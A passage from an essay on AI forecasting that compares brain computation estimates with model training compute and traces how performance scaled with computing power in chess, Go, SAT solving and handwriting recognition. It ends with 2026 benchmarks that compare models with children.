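Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup>. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough, though a better engineer might need far fewer. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. Byrnes's gaming card, at about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, falls in the lower half of the range.

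### Programs that do part of the brain's work

Carlsmith also updated Moravec's method. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina turns out to anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when something expected fails to appear, and adapt to changes in light. Recent networks that predict the retina's output need roughly 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling them up to the whole brain gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts little weight on this estimate because such networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

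Another estimate compares the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, with an image-recognition network. EfficientNet-B2, which sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, uses 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per picture, or 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. If recognising things as well as a person does takes 100 times as much, it needs 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. If this work also occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain, the whole brain would need 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up", and other choices give anything from 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>. The estimate is still a useful check on the range obtained by counting signals, because only quite strange inputs would push it far above 10<sup>17</sup>.

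Physics sets a rough upper limit on the computing needed to match a brain. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> ordinary FLOP/s. The limit is not strict, because a brain need not work by erasing bits the way a chip does, but Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching a brain takes more.

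### The brain of a young child

These estimates are for adults, but a young child's brain is already close to full size. It reaches adult volume at around six, and its synapses are densest at two or three, according to *Trajectories of Brain Lactate*, a paper on brain chemistry in childhood.

A child's brain also uses more energy than an adult's. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used brain scans to estimate the brain's glucose use from birth to adulthood. It peaks in childhood, at 66 per cent of the energy the body uses at rest and 43 per cent of the child's daily energy needs. The usual figure for an adult's brain is 20 to 25 per cent of resting use. By one set of measurements, cited in *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies*, the brain uses glucose at the adult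 rate by the age of two and at twice that rate by three or four.

A growing brain uses some of its fuel for growth, so fuel use doesn't directly measure computing. Even if computing doubled along with fuel use, the difference would hardly matter when the estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, so the adult figures are good enough for a child.

### Which machines were fast enough

The Cray-1 of 1976 had a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP/s, which was 60,000 times too slow to match a brain even at the low figure of 10<sup>13</sup>. The best supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, or a few times 10<sup>12</sup> instructions a second, which is still below that figure. A typical AI program that year had 500 MIPS, which was too slow by a factor of 20,000.

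By 2015, whether machines were below a child's brain in computing power depended on the estimate used for the brain. Tianhe-2's peak of 5.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s was 5,500 times an estimate of 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, 55 times an estimate of 10<sup>15</sup>, and about half an estimate of 10<sup>17</sup>.

But this only shows which machines could have run a mind that had already learned. A child has to learn first, and so does a program that nobody knows how to write by hand. Five years is about 1.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, so a brain that does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second does about 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> of them by the fifth birthday. The comparable figure for an AI model is its training compute, the total number of operations used to train it.

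*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives a training compute of about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP for ResNet-152, one of the best image-recognition networks of 2015. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the training compute of leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Counting back three years from ResNet-152 at that rate gives roughly 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP for 2012. Counting forward three years from Google's language model PaLM, which took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train in 2022, gives about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> for 2025. Starting from GPT-3's 10<sup>23</sup> in 2020 gives almost the same number. Both extrapolated figures could be several times too high or too low, since companies often don't publish how much computing they use.

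The last three columns show the computing used to train each model as a multiple of the computing a child's brain does in five years, assuming a slow, medium or fast brain.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Brain at 10<sup>13</sup> | Brain at 10<sup>15</sup> | Brain at 10<sup>17</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading network, 2012 | about 10<sup>17</sup> | 1/20,000 | 1/2,000,000 | 1/200,000,000 |
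| ResNet-152, 2015 | about 10<sup>19</sup> | 1/200 | 1/20,000 | 1/2,000,000 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | about 10<sup>23</sup> | 60 | 0.6 | 1/200 |
| Frontier model, 2025 | about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

ResNet-152 used far less computing than a five-year-old's brain, whichever estimate of the brain's speed one picks. The two would be equal only if the whole brain did about 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second, just 60 times what Moravec allowed for the retina. Models overtook the child in about 2018 if the brain is slow, 2020 if it is middling and 2023 if it is fast, so the frontier model of 2025 was ahead across the whole range. It would still be behind, by a factor of nearly a thousand, only if the brain did close to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, a level outside that range to which Carlsmith gives less than a 10 per cent chance.

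The calculation supports Moravec for most of the period. At its peak speed, the Cray-1 would have needed 300,000 years to do the operations a child's brain does in five years, using the low estimate of the brain's speed, and 30 million years using the middle estimate. Researchers could not have tested any idea about learning at a child's scale on such a machine, so the failures of those decades are poor evidence that the ideas were bad.

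The support is weaker for 2015. At peak speed, Tianhe-2 could have done five years of a child's brain's computing in eight hours on the low estimate of the brain's speed, 34 days on the middle estimate and nine years on the high one. Real programs seldom come near peak speed, and nobody would have lent AI researchers the machine for long. Still, on the lower two estimates, the computing power existed and nobody used it to train a child-like machine. McCarthy would say this was because nobody knew what to train.

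The comparison also assumes that a machine learns as much from each operation as a child does. ResNet-152 learned only to label pictures. A language model uses its operations to process text, while a child's brain uses many of its own for breathing, balance and keeping still.

### Cotra's forecast

Open Philanthropy wanted Carlsmith's figures for a forecast of when someone could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. His colleague Ajeya Cotra took up that question in 2020 in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has published a summary of it.

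Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods. She weighted six possible answers, each tied in some way to biology.

| Assumption about the training needed | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| As much as a brain computes from birth to 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| A brain-sized network, short tasks | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| A brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
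| A brain-sized network, long tasks | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| As many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| As much as all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that all six are far too low. The three rows for brain-sized networks differ in how long it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This is immediate for a model learning to predict the next word, but it might take years for one learning to run a company, which also needs far more computing for each piece of feedback.

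The first row extends the five-year calculation to adulthood. Thirty-two years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so a brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would do 10<sup>24</sup> operations, yet Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher. She thought machines learn less efficiently than brains, because human inventions usually perform worse than natural ones. *Open Thread 422*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives her adjustment for this as about two and a half orders of magnitude, give or take one. With the same adjustment, the child's five years come to about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the frontier model of 2025 is only about four times ahead.

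Cotra then estimated how much computing laboratories could afford. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and the amount required to halve every two to three years as methods improved. She also expected spending to grow to as much as 1 per cent of the largest country's economy. Together, these estimates gave a 10 per cent chance of a transformative model by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and about 78 per cent by 2100.

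### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, considers the whole approach mistaken. His reply is an imaginary conversation across several decades, starting with Moravec in 1988. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph. Yudkowsky compares Moravec's hard work on the retina to looking for lost keys under the streetlight because the light is better there.

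A brain runs on about 20 watts, but the date when computers could first draw 20 watts can't be used to predict when AI should arrive, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people take comparisons of computing power seriously only because they know so little about either side. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain must do anything that takes it about half a second in about 100 steps, with billions of cells working at once. A chip can do a billion steps one after another in that time. Some jobs that take a brain an enormous number of operations should therefore take a computer far fewer.

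He also applies Moravec's reasoning to smaller brains. If machines with a brain's computing power soon do what the brain does, the supercomputers of the 1980s should have matched the sight and agility of spiders, but they did not.

The 20-watt comparison is a weaker objection than it looks. What a program can work out depends on the operations it performs, not on how much electricity they use. Operations are therefore the better thing to compare, although two programs can need very different numbers of them for the same task. Carlsmith accepts much of this, since his figure estimates how much computing would be enough.

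The objection limits what the five-year sum can prove about 1975 to 2015, because a machine far less powerful than a brain may still be powerful enough to run a really good program. McCarthy could have accepted every estimate in this section and still believed that a PDP-10 was enough. But knowing that such a program might exist doesn't help a researcher who doesn't have it. For someone who has to find it by training and experiment, the brain at least shows how much computing was enough for one learner.

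### What went wrong with the forecast

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander checked how accurate Cotra's inputs had been. By then most people in the discussion expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so her median of 2052 looked late. Alexander draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of real data with the inputs used by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who had extended her model.

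Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computing were close, but she did not account for companies training each model for longer. Her largest error by far was in how fast methods would improve. She expected better methods to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the measured gain was about 200 per cent, or a tripling. Including the smaller errors, she had expected the useful computing behind the best models to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates give growth of about 600-fold and about 140,000-fold.

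Cotra took her rate mainly from one study, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, because labelling pictures is a narrow task that many people were trying to improve. But even without her adjustment, the study implies an improvement of only about 70 per cent a year. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2020 matching AlexNet was easy. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part.

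The estimate of the brain's computing power mattered much less. Alexander reports that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the assumption of a brain-sized network with tasks of hours to days. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by about a year. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version of the model, the median was 2030.

This does not confirm the brain estimates. Nobody can check how much computing a transformative model needs until one exists, and Alexander says he is partly going on a feeling when he remarks that the anchors fit how far AI has come and still has to go. The handicap for machines is also open to doubt. A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, pointed out that Cotra based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with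 the state of AI in 2020 and would have given nearly the same handicap twenty years earlier or later.

Yudkowsky had expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks that had not happened by early 2026, and that progress could still be measured in the units Cotra chose. But Yudkowsky had also said that the computing needed depends on what people know, and Cotra's forecast failed on that point. By measured rates in the 2020s, the number of operations used in training grew about 3.6-fold a year and better methods made each operation three times as effective each year, so better methods contributed nearly as much as added computing.

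## How much ability extra computing power buys, where it has been measured

Those rates are from the 2020s. For the years before 2015, the longest records of how much extra computing power improved performance come from games, where every match produces an indisputable score.

### Chess ratings in a straight line

Chess federations rank players by the Elo rating, named after its inventor, Arpad Elo. Only the gap between two ratings matters. With a win worth one point and a draw half a point, a player rated *D* points above an opponent should collect this share of the points:

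1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

A rating gap of 100 points gives the stronger player an expected 64 per cent of the game points. A gap of 200 gives 76 per cent, and a gap of 400 gives 91 per cent, or ten game points for every one the opponent gets.

In January 2018 Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, published a graph of the best chess programs' ratings on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. The ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, by about 50 points a year, while computing power grew exponentially and, he says, so did the performance of the algorithms. One such series, the Swedish list of computer ratings, begins in 1984 with a machine rated 1631 on a 4 MHz chip, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. By 2005 a program on an ordinary 1,200 MHz processor had passed the best human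 players. In *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the Swedish ratings and found none as large as ten years of ordinary progress.

Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, gives a longer series of computer chess ratings, from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. The number of move sequences a machine could explore rose ten-millionfold over that period, so ratings rose about 270 points for each tenfold increase. Moravec attributes the gain partly to speed and partly to a handful of good ideas and large stores of worked-out openings and endings.

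Kaufman (2024), in *The future of computer chess*, an online discussion, objects that a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the ratio of the two players' scores, because every 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. He bets that the ratio grows almost in direct proportion to computing power. By Moravec's figures it grew more slowly, since ten times the computing power multiplied it by less than five, even with the gains from better programs included.

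Felten had answered the same objection in CITP's follow-up post *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). Anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential curve by changing the scale, so he asks which scale people find natural. The US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide, and chess officials had adopted Elo's system long before anyone used it to argue about AI. That is a reasonable defence, but on either scale a program needed roughly ten times the computing power, and some better ideas, to take four fifths of the points from its predecessor.

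Chess ratings also have a ceiling, because no one can do better than perfect play, and more computing power cannot raise a program's rating beyond it. Felten cites an estimate of about 3600 for perfect play, at a time when the best programs were rated 3400 to 3500.

### Five fields compared

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, asked whether the chess pattern holds elsewhere. They collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, so that every tenfold increase in computing power counts as an equal step.

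| Field | Change that went with ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 94% | 22 |
| Oil drilling by BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |

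In all five, exponential growth in computing power went with roughly steady improvement. Weather forecasting shows one reason why each improvement takes so much computing power. The program divides the air into blocks and works out how each one affects its neighbours. Halving the length, width and height of the blocks gives eight times as many to compute. Between 1972 and 2017, the three-day error of the US forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees to 3.0. At the study's yearly growth rate, computing power increased about a hundred-million-fold over the same period.

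BP's 43 points are a large gain, but drilling also got harder as companies used up the easy sites. The growth in BP's computing power added about ten points a year to the success rate, while the growing difficulty took away fourteen.

In the third column, the 88 per cent for chess means that a line based on computing power alone accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in the ratings. This is not the share of progress that faster machines caused, because programs improved in the same years and the figure includes much of what the programmers did. Thompson and colleagues argue that the effect is causal, and point to direct tests by engineers as evidence. The US weather service, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. Such a test shows that computing power helps, but not how much of forty years of progress came from faster machines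 rather than better programs.

Thompson and colleagues cite a result that is hard to reconcile with the 88 per cent figure. A modern chess program running on a single home computer from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue needed 480 special processors to reach that level a few years later, so two decades of better software could replace most of a supercomputer.

### Go before 2015

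Go is harder than chess for this kind of search. After one move by each player, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has almost 130,000. A program that looks ahead move by move can therefore search far fewer moves ahead in Go in the same time. Judging who is winning is also harder in Go.

Until 2000, the winner of a yearly computer Go tournament could play for a prize against strong players in their early teens. The program started with extra stones on the board as a handicap. According to Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, the record improved from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't improve at all over another three years. By the usual account, the best program of 1997, the year Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, could beat an 11-year-old only with an 11-stone start. An astrophysicist told the *New York Times* that year that it might be a hundred years before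 a computer beat the best Go players.

Over three decades Go programs improved by about a stone a year, and in 2006 they began using a new method, Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, a program using this method plays many games from there to the end, largely at random, and prefers the moves that win most often, rather than relying on hand-written rules. This brought programs to the level of an advanced amateur on a small board. It also let them make good use of extra computing power, since a faster machine can play more of these trial games. In tests that Grace collected, each doubling of computing power added around 100 Elo points, though the gain shrank as the doublings went on. In 2008 the developers of one program, MoGo, moved it to a supercomputer.

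In 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil, becoming the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. The version that beat Lee Sedol a few months later used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, by a rough count of processors. Nobody in 1997 could have bought a machine that powerful, and the Go programs of the time would probably have made poor use of it, because they had neither Monte Carlo tree search nor AlphaGo's networks trained on games.

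### Old programs on new machines

For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, Grace examined how algorithms improve over time in logic puzzles, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. Where she could, she isolated the contribution of algorithms by subtracting an estimate of hardware's contribution from the total improvement. The gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from faster hardware, so hardware accounted for between half and two thirds of the total.

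These shares are rough estimates. In chess, Grace's sources put the value of doubling a processor's speed anywhere between nothing and 60 Elo points. With a doubling every eighteen months, that is up to 40 of the 50 points that programs gained each year, so "about half" is only a reasonable middle estimate. Some of her other examples come from advocates. According to a report in favour of large-scale simulation, between 1970 and 1995 faster computers sped up one kind of physics calculation a thousandfold and better algorithms sped it up ten-millionfold. Grace warns that authors probably chose such examples because the progress was fast. Her survey also stops in 2013, and AI Impacts adds that machine learning has progressed faster since.

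Running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones separates the gains from hardware and software more cleanly. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this for satisfiability (SAT) problems, in which a program must find a set of yes-or-no choices that meets every listed condition or prove that none exists. They used a 467 MHz computer from 1999 and a 2019 computer that ran at about 3,000 MHz, and tested three programs from each period on both. They allowed 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

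| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Programs from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

New programs on the old machine did slightly better than old programs on the new one. If each group uses whichever of its three programs does best on a given problem, both solve 124. New hardware alone added 27 problems and new software alone added 41, but the two together added 138. Part of the extra gain from combining them may come from the choice of problems, since many could be slightly too hard to solve with either improvement alone.

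How much a faster computer helps can depend almost entirely on the program it runs. Grasp, a program from 1996, solved 73 problems on the computer from 1999 and only 76 on the new one. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, went from 77 to 195. On the old computer, it solved only four more problems than Grasp, a program 23 years older. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it heavily to modern hardware.

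The result also depends on the starting date. In the late 1990s, SAT programs began to learn from each dead end and avoid repeating it. All three "old" programs in the comparison already did this. The researchers also tried three other old programs, and each solved fewer than 20 of the 200 problems, even on the 2019 machine. The computer scientist Donald Knuth's versions of the older method solved at most 45. If programs like these had represented the old software, the comparison would have easily favored better software over faster hardware.

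### A 1989 network run again

Someone has also repeated an old experiment in reading handwriting, which is closer to what a three-year-old does than solving SAT problems is. In the original 1989 experiment, LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. The network had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network misread 5 per cent of the test digits.

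Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt the network in 2022. The original images seem to be lost, so he made a similar set from a later collection. His laptop finished the training in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast as the original computer. The rebuilt network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, or 4.1 per cent, which was much the same as the original.

Karpathy then added modern methods while keeping the network's size and the number of original images the same. He changed how the program measured its errors and how it adjusted itself to reduce them. He shifted the images by a pixel at random, so that the network rarely trained on exactly the same image twice, and he switched off random parts of the network during training, which stops it from memorising examples. The errors fell from 82 to 32. This took nearly four times as much training, which would have taken almost twelve days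 in 1989.

More data also helped. With about 50,000 images, the network made 54 errors using the old methods and 24 using the new ones. Most of the improvement would therefore have been possible on the 1989 machine, if its owners had known the new methods and could wait twelve days. Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements and thought further gains would need a larger network, which in 1989 would have required a larger computer.

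The laptop's speed still mattered to the experiment, because a researcher who waits 90 seconds for each result can try in an afternoon what would have taken the 1989 team many months. Moravec's argument for experimenting with faster machines applies here, even though speed alone did not improve the network.

### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers now often summarise what larger training runs buy by a scaling law, a fitted formula that links a model's error to its training compute, its size or its data. The simplest kind is a power law:

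error = *a* × *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>

Here *C* is the training compute, *a* sets the starting level and *b* determines how fast the error falls. If *b* is 0.05, a millionfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 1,000,000<sup>−0.05</sup>, which is 10<sup>−0.3</sup>, or almost exactly one half. A model that got 20 per cent of its answers wrong would then get 10 per cent wrong. Reaching 5 per cent would take another millionfold increase, a trillionfold in all.

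At Moore's pace of one doubling every two years, computing power grows a millionfold in forty years. If *b* were 0.05 and nothing else improved, the growth from 1975 to 2015 would have halved the error once. The result depends heavily on *b*, since at 0.1 a thousandfold increase would be enough.

Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to their weather data and got a *b* of about 0.036 for three-day forecasts. With that value, a hundred-million-fold increase in computing power multiplies the error by about 0.52, reducing it from 5.8 degrees to 3.0, which matches the record. Their straight line, which drops by a third of a degree for every tenfold increase, fits the same forty-five years of measurements about equally well, so a good fit does not make either formula a reliable guide to later years. After nine more tenfold increases, the straight line gives an error of zero, while the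 power law still gives about 1.4 degrees.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) give a similar warning for AI in *From AGI to ASI*. They write that scaling laws have predicted improvement very well over a limited range, but that simple ones sometimes break down. They think exponential growth in computing power, counting gains from better algorithms, could bring linear growth in abilities, exponential growth or something in between.

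### Methods that pay off only on large machines

Karpathy's experiment gives a reason to doubt that the contributions of algorithms and hardware can be separated. When he shrank a transformer, the design behind today's language models, to the size of the 1989 network, it could not match the older design. He also notes that several other modern inventions become relevant only in much larger networks. Grace's subtraction, like most measurements of progress in AI, treats the two contributions as separate.

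Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that most of the gain in efficiency in language models came from a few innovations that save a larger share of the computing on large training runs than on small ones. The main one was the switch to transformers from an older design, the LSTM. Many other improvements help about equally at any size. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the size of the baseline model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes progress that is greater at larger scale as a rise in the exponent of the scaling law.

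A hypothetical example shows how much that can matter. Suppose two methods do equally well on a small training run, so a researcher comparing them there would see no advantage in the new one. One unit of compute is the amount used in that run. The old method has an exponent of 0.05 and the new one 0.06. The new method needs 100,000 units to match what the old one achieves with a million, so it is ten times as efficient. It needs ten billion to match what the old one achieves with a trillion, so it is a hundred times as efficient at that scale.

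Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that an important method can look modest until it is run with a lot of computing power. Their evidence comes from language models. If the same holds for earlier work, a researcher in the decades at 1 MIPS could have had a good idea, tested it fairly on the machine available and dropped it because it hardly helped. Weak machines would then be part of the reason good ideas were missing.

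*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this. Let *T* be training compute and *A* the quality of the algorithms. The usual assumption is that ability equals *A* × *T*, so better algorithms multiply ability by the same factor on any machine. In the extreme version, ability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 raises ability from 10 to 100, but raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing unless *T* also increases.

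The same paper offers another reading of Gundlach's result, that researchers may have found methods suited to large machines because their machines kept getting larger. If computers had stayed the same size, researchers might have worked on methods for that size and made progress there instead. McCarthy would have liked this reading, since it allows that good programs for small computers may exist that nobody looked for hard enough. Choosing between the two readings would require a field in which computing power stayed constant for a long time while many capable people kept working. AI before 1990 comes closest, but fewer people worked in it, and they had little of the data that later methods needed.

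### From a lower error to a child's abilities

Each of these curves tracks one score on one task, and an average score can improve a great deal while the hardest part of the task stays out of reach. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who said that a program working out what a pronoun refers to can be right about 75 or 80 per cent of the time by always choosing the most recent possible noun. In Lenat's example, the police arrest the demonstrators because "they" either feared or advocated violence. The rule picks the demonstrators both times, which is right only for "advocated". A program could halve its errors by handling more of the easy cases and still fail whenever the answer depends on why people act as they do. Davis thought in 2012 that language and vision programs tended to level off well below human ability for this kind of reason. Programs have improved a lot since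 then, but falling error rates in 2012 were not enough to predict that.

The average can also make a program look further from success than it is. Suppose a robot must get twenty movements right to tie a shoelace. If it fails at 20 per cent of movements, it ties the lace about once in ninety attempts. At 10 per cent it succeeds about once in eight, and at 5 per cent more than once in three. Someone who counted only tied shoelaces would see almost no progress for a long time and then rapid progress, even though the error rate on each movement was falling steadily.

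Progress on one task also does not carry over to another at a known rate. Chess and Go both have fixed rules and a clear winner, but by 1997 chess programs could beat any human player, while the best Go program needed a huge head start against a child. The slope relating computing power to performance differed in each field that Thompson and colleagues studied, and they could estimate it only after the fact.

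Nobody had a score for much of what a three-year-old does, so nobody could estimate how much extra computing power improved it. Grace expects progress on well-defined measures to overstate the progress people care about, because researchers work on what they can measure. Her example is speech recognition, where counting errors in a few set conditions is easier than finding out how many everyday situations a program works in. ConceptNet did well on vocabulary and badly on explanations, and a single error rate would not have captured both results.

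## What happened after 2015, when far more computing power was used

After 2015, laboratories gave learning programs far more computing power and observed the results, which was close to the experiment Moravec had asked for in 1976. By the estimates used above to compare models with a child's brain, the training compute of the leading model rose from about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2012 to about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> in 2025, a factor of two billion. The power of personal computers had grown by only about a twentieth of that factor in the forty years to 2015. The 2025 figure is an extrapolation, but by 2022 training PaLM had already taken 25 million times the 2012 amount.

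The three explanations implied different results from using far more computing power. Moravec expected abilities to appear as machines became more powerful. McCarthy doubted that any machine would get far with the ideas of 1976, and Gopnik doubted that any would match young children before researchers knew how children choose their guesses.

### What else changed

Cheaper chips accounted for only a small part of the growth. If the price of an operation halves every two to two and a half years, it falls roughly 40- to 90-fold in thirteen years. The remaining factor of at least 20 million came from laboratories buying more chips and running them for longer. Before 1990, by Moravec's account, AI laboratories had mostly used better hardware to save money. After 2012, they spent more money to get more computing power.

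The training data changed as well. AlexNet learned from about a million labelled photographs in 2012, and GPT-3 learned from hundreds of billions of tokens of text in 2020. Text also contains information that a photograph's label, such as "sunscreen", does not, including many explanations of why people put it on.

Researchers changed the programs too. They introduced the transformer in 2017, and in the 2020s better methods roughly tripled the effect of each operation every year. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion adjustable numbers, sixteen times as many as GPT-3, but it divides many of them among 896 blocks and uses only 16 blocks at a time. Kimi (2026) reports that new designs and training methods let the model get about 2.5 times as much out of the same computing as the previous version.

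No laboratory has reported training a network of 2012 design with the computing power of 2025. Changes in AI since 2015 therefore reflect the combined effects of computing power, data, money and new methods, and only a few results separate those effects.

### Brooks's four goals in 2026

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 multimodal models (language models that also take in images) with 1,547 children aged five to twelve in Colombia, Canada and Germany. It covers parts of Brooks's goals for object recognition, language and social understanding, using multiple-choice questions from six tasks designed for children. Each model answered every question at least ten times, with the options in a different order. The children's test picked easier or harder questions as it went along, so the researchers estimated statistically how each child would have done on the questions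 they weren't given.

Each vocabulary question gives a word and four pictures, and the models were good at choosing the right picture. The best of them are probably better than Brooks's two-year-old at naming things in pictures. But Brooks also had in mind a child who, when looking for somewhere to sit, prefers a rock with something behind it to lean on, and matching a picture to the word "chair" doesn't test that ability.

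The models also did well at matching sentences with pictures. Current chatbots can explain why people wear sunscreen or shake hands, so the gap that ConceptNet showed in 2015 has closed. Brooks, however, was describing a child in conversation, who knows when she is interrupting, can work out who in a group of three or four is talking to her without hearing her name, and notices when someone she knows sounds different from usual. Tests that use single written sentences do not measure these abilities, so the spoken part of his language goal remains open.

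Tan and colleagues tested social understanding with short stories and questions about what the characters believe and feel. The larger a model was, the more its pattern of answers resembled that of the more able children, while the smallest models resembled the less able children, who were often younger. This pattern is more informative than a score alone because it suggests that the same questions are hard for models and children. However, the test was multiple choice, so the right answer was always among the options. Brooks's eight-year-old can also see a stranger looking for something, guess what it is and say "over there". Models working on real tasks can be bad at guessing what someone wants. Kimi lists among K3's faults that it may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when the user's wishes are unclear.

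The evidence is thinnest for dexterity. Before reaching for something, a six-year-old judges whether it will take one hand, two hands or her whole body, and she shapes her hand on the way. When Brooks set the goals, he wrote that no robot could do the tasks on his list in an unfamiliar place with unfamiliar objects. In a later essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that the current generation of human-shaped robots will not become dexterous either, despite funding of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. This is a forecast rather than a measurement, and Brooks has strong views on the subject. The long lists of test results that companies publish for their language models add little evidence. Kimi's announcement of K3, for example, has 35 rows of scores for coding, office work, reasoning and vision, but none for handling physical objects.

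Brooks also complained more generally that AI systems were programs that people started when they wanted something and that could not look after themselves. This has changed somewhat. Kimi reports that K3 designed a small computer chip in a single 48-hour run without help, although the chip has worked only in simulation, and people still chose the task and supplied the computers. The contrast with a child is now stranger than it was in 2015, because models that could do an engineer's work had trouble with puzzles from a children's activity book.

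### Puzzles for three-year-olds

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what models can see with as little help from language as possible. They chose about 100 pictures from textbooks for children under twelve and standard tests of visual development, then searched the web for similar ones. From roughly 4,000 candidates they kept 388, each with a question whose answer two experts had checked independently. The puzzles fall into 22 types, such as following one line through a tangle or counting the blocks in a stack.

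Eighty children from a single school population, 20 each at ages three, six, ten and twelve, took a shorter version of the test with only 20 of the 388 puzzles. Each group had one 45-minute lesson to complete it. Most of the leading models did worse than the average three-year-old. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the only one consistently above that level, and it was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds. That gap is about four puzzles, so its exact size could easily change with a different choice of puzzles.

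Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, did the full set and scored 94.1 per cent. Gemini scored 49.7 per cent, and its results varied a great deal from one type to another.

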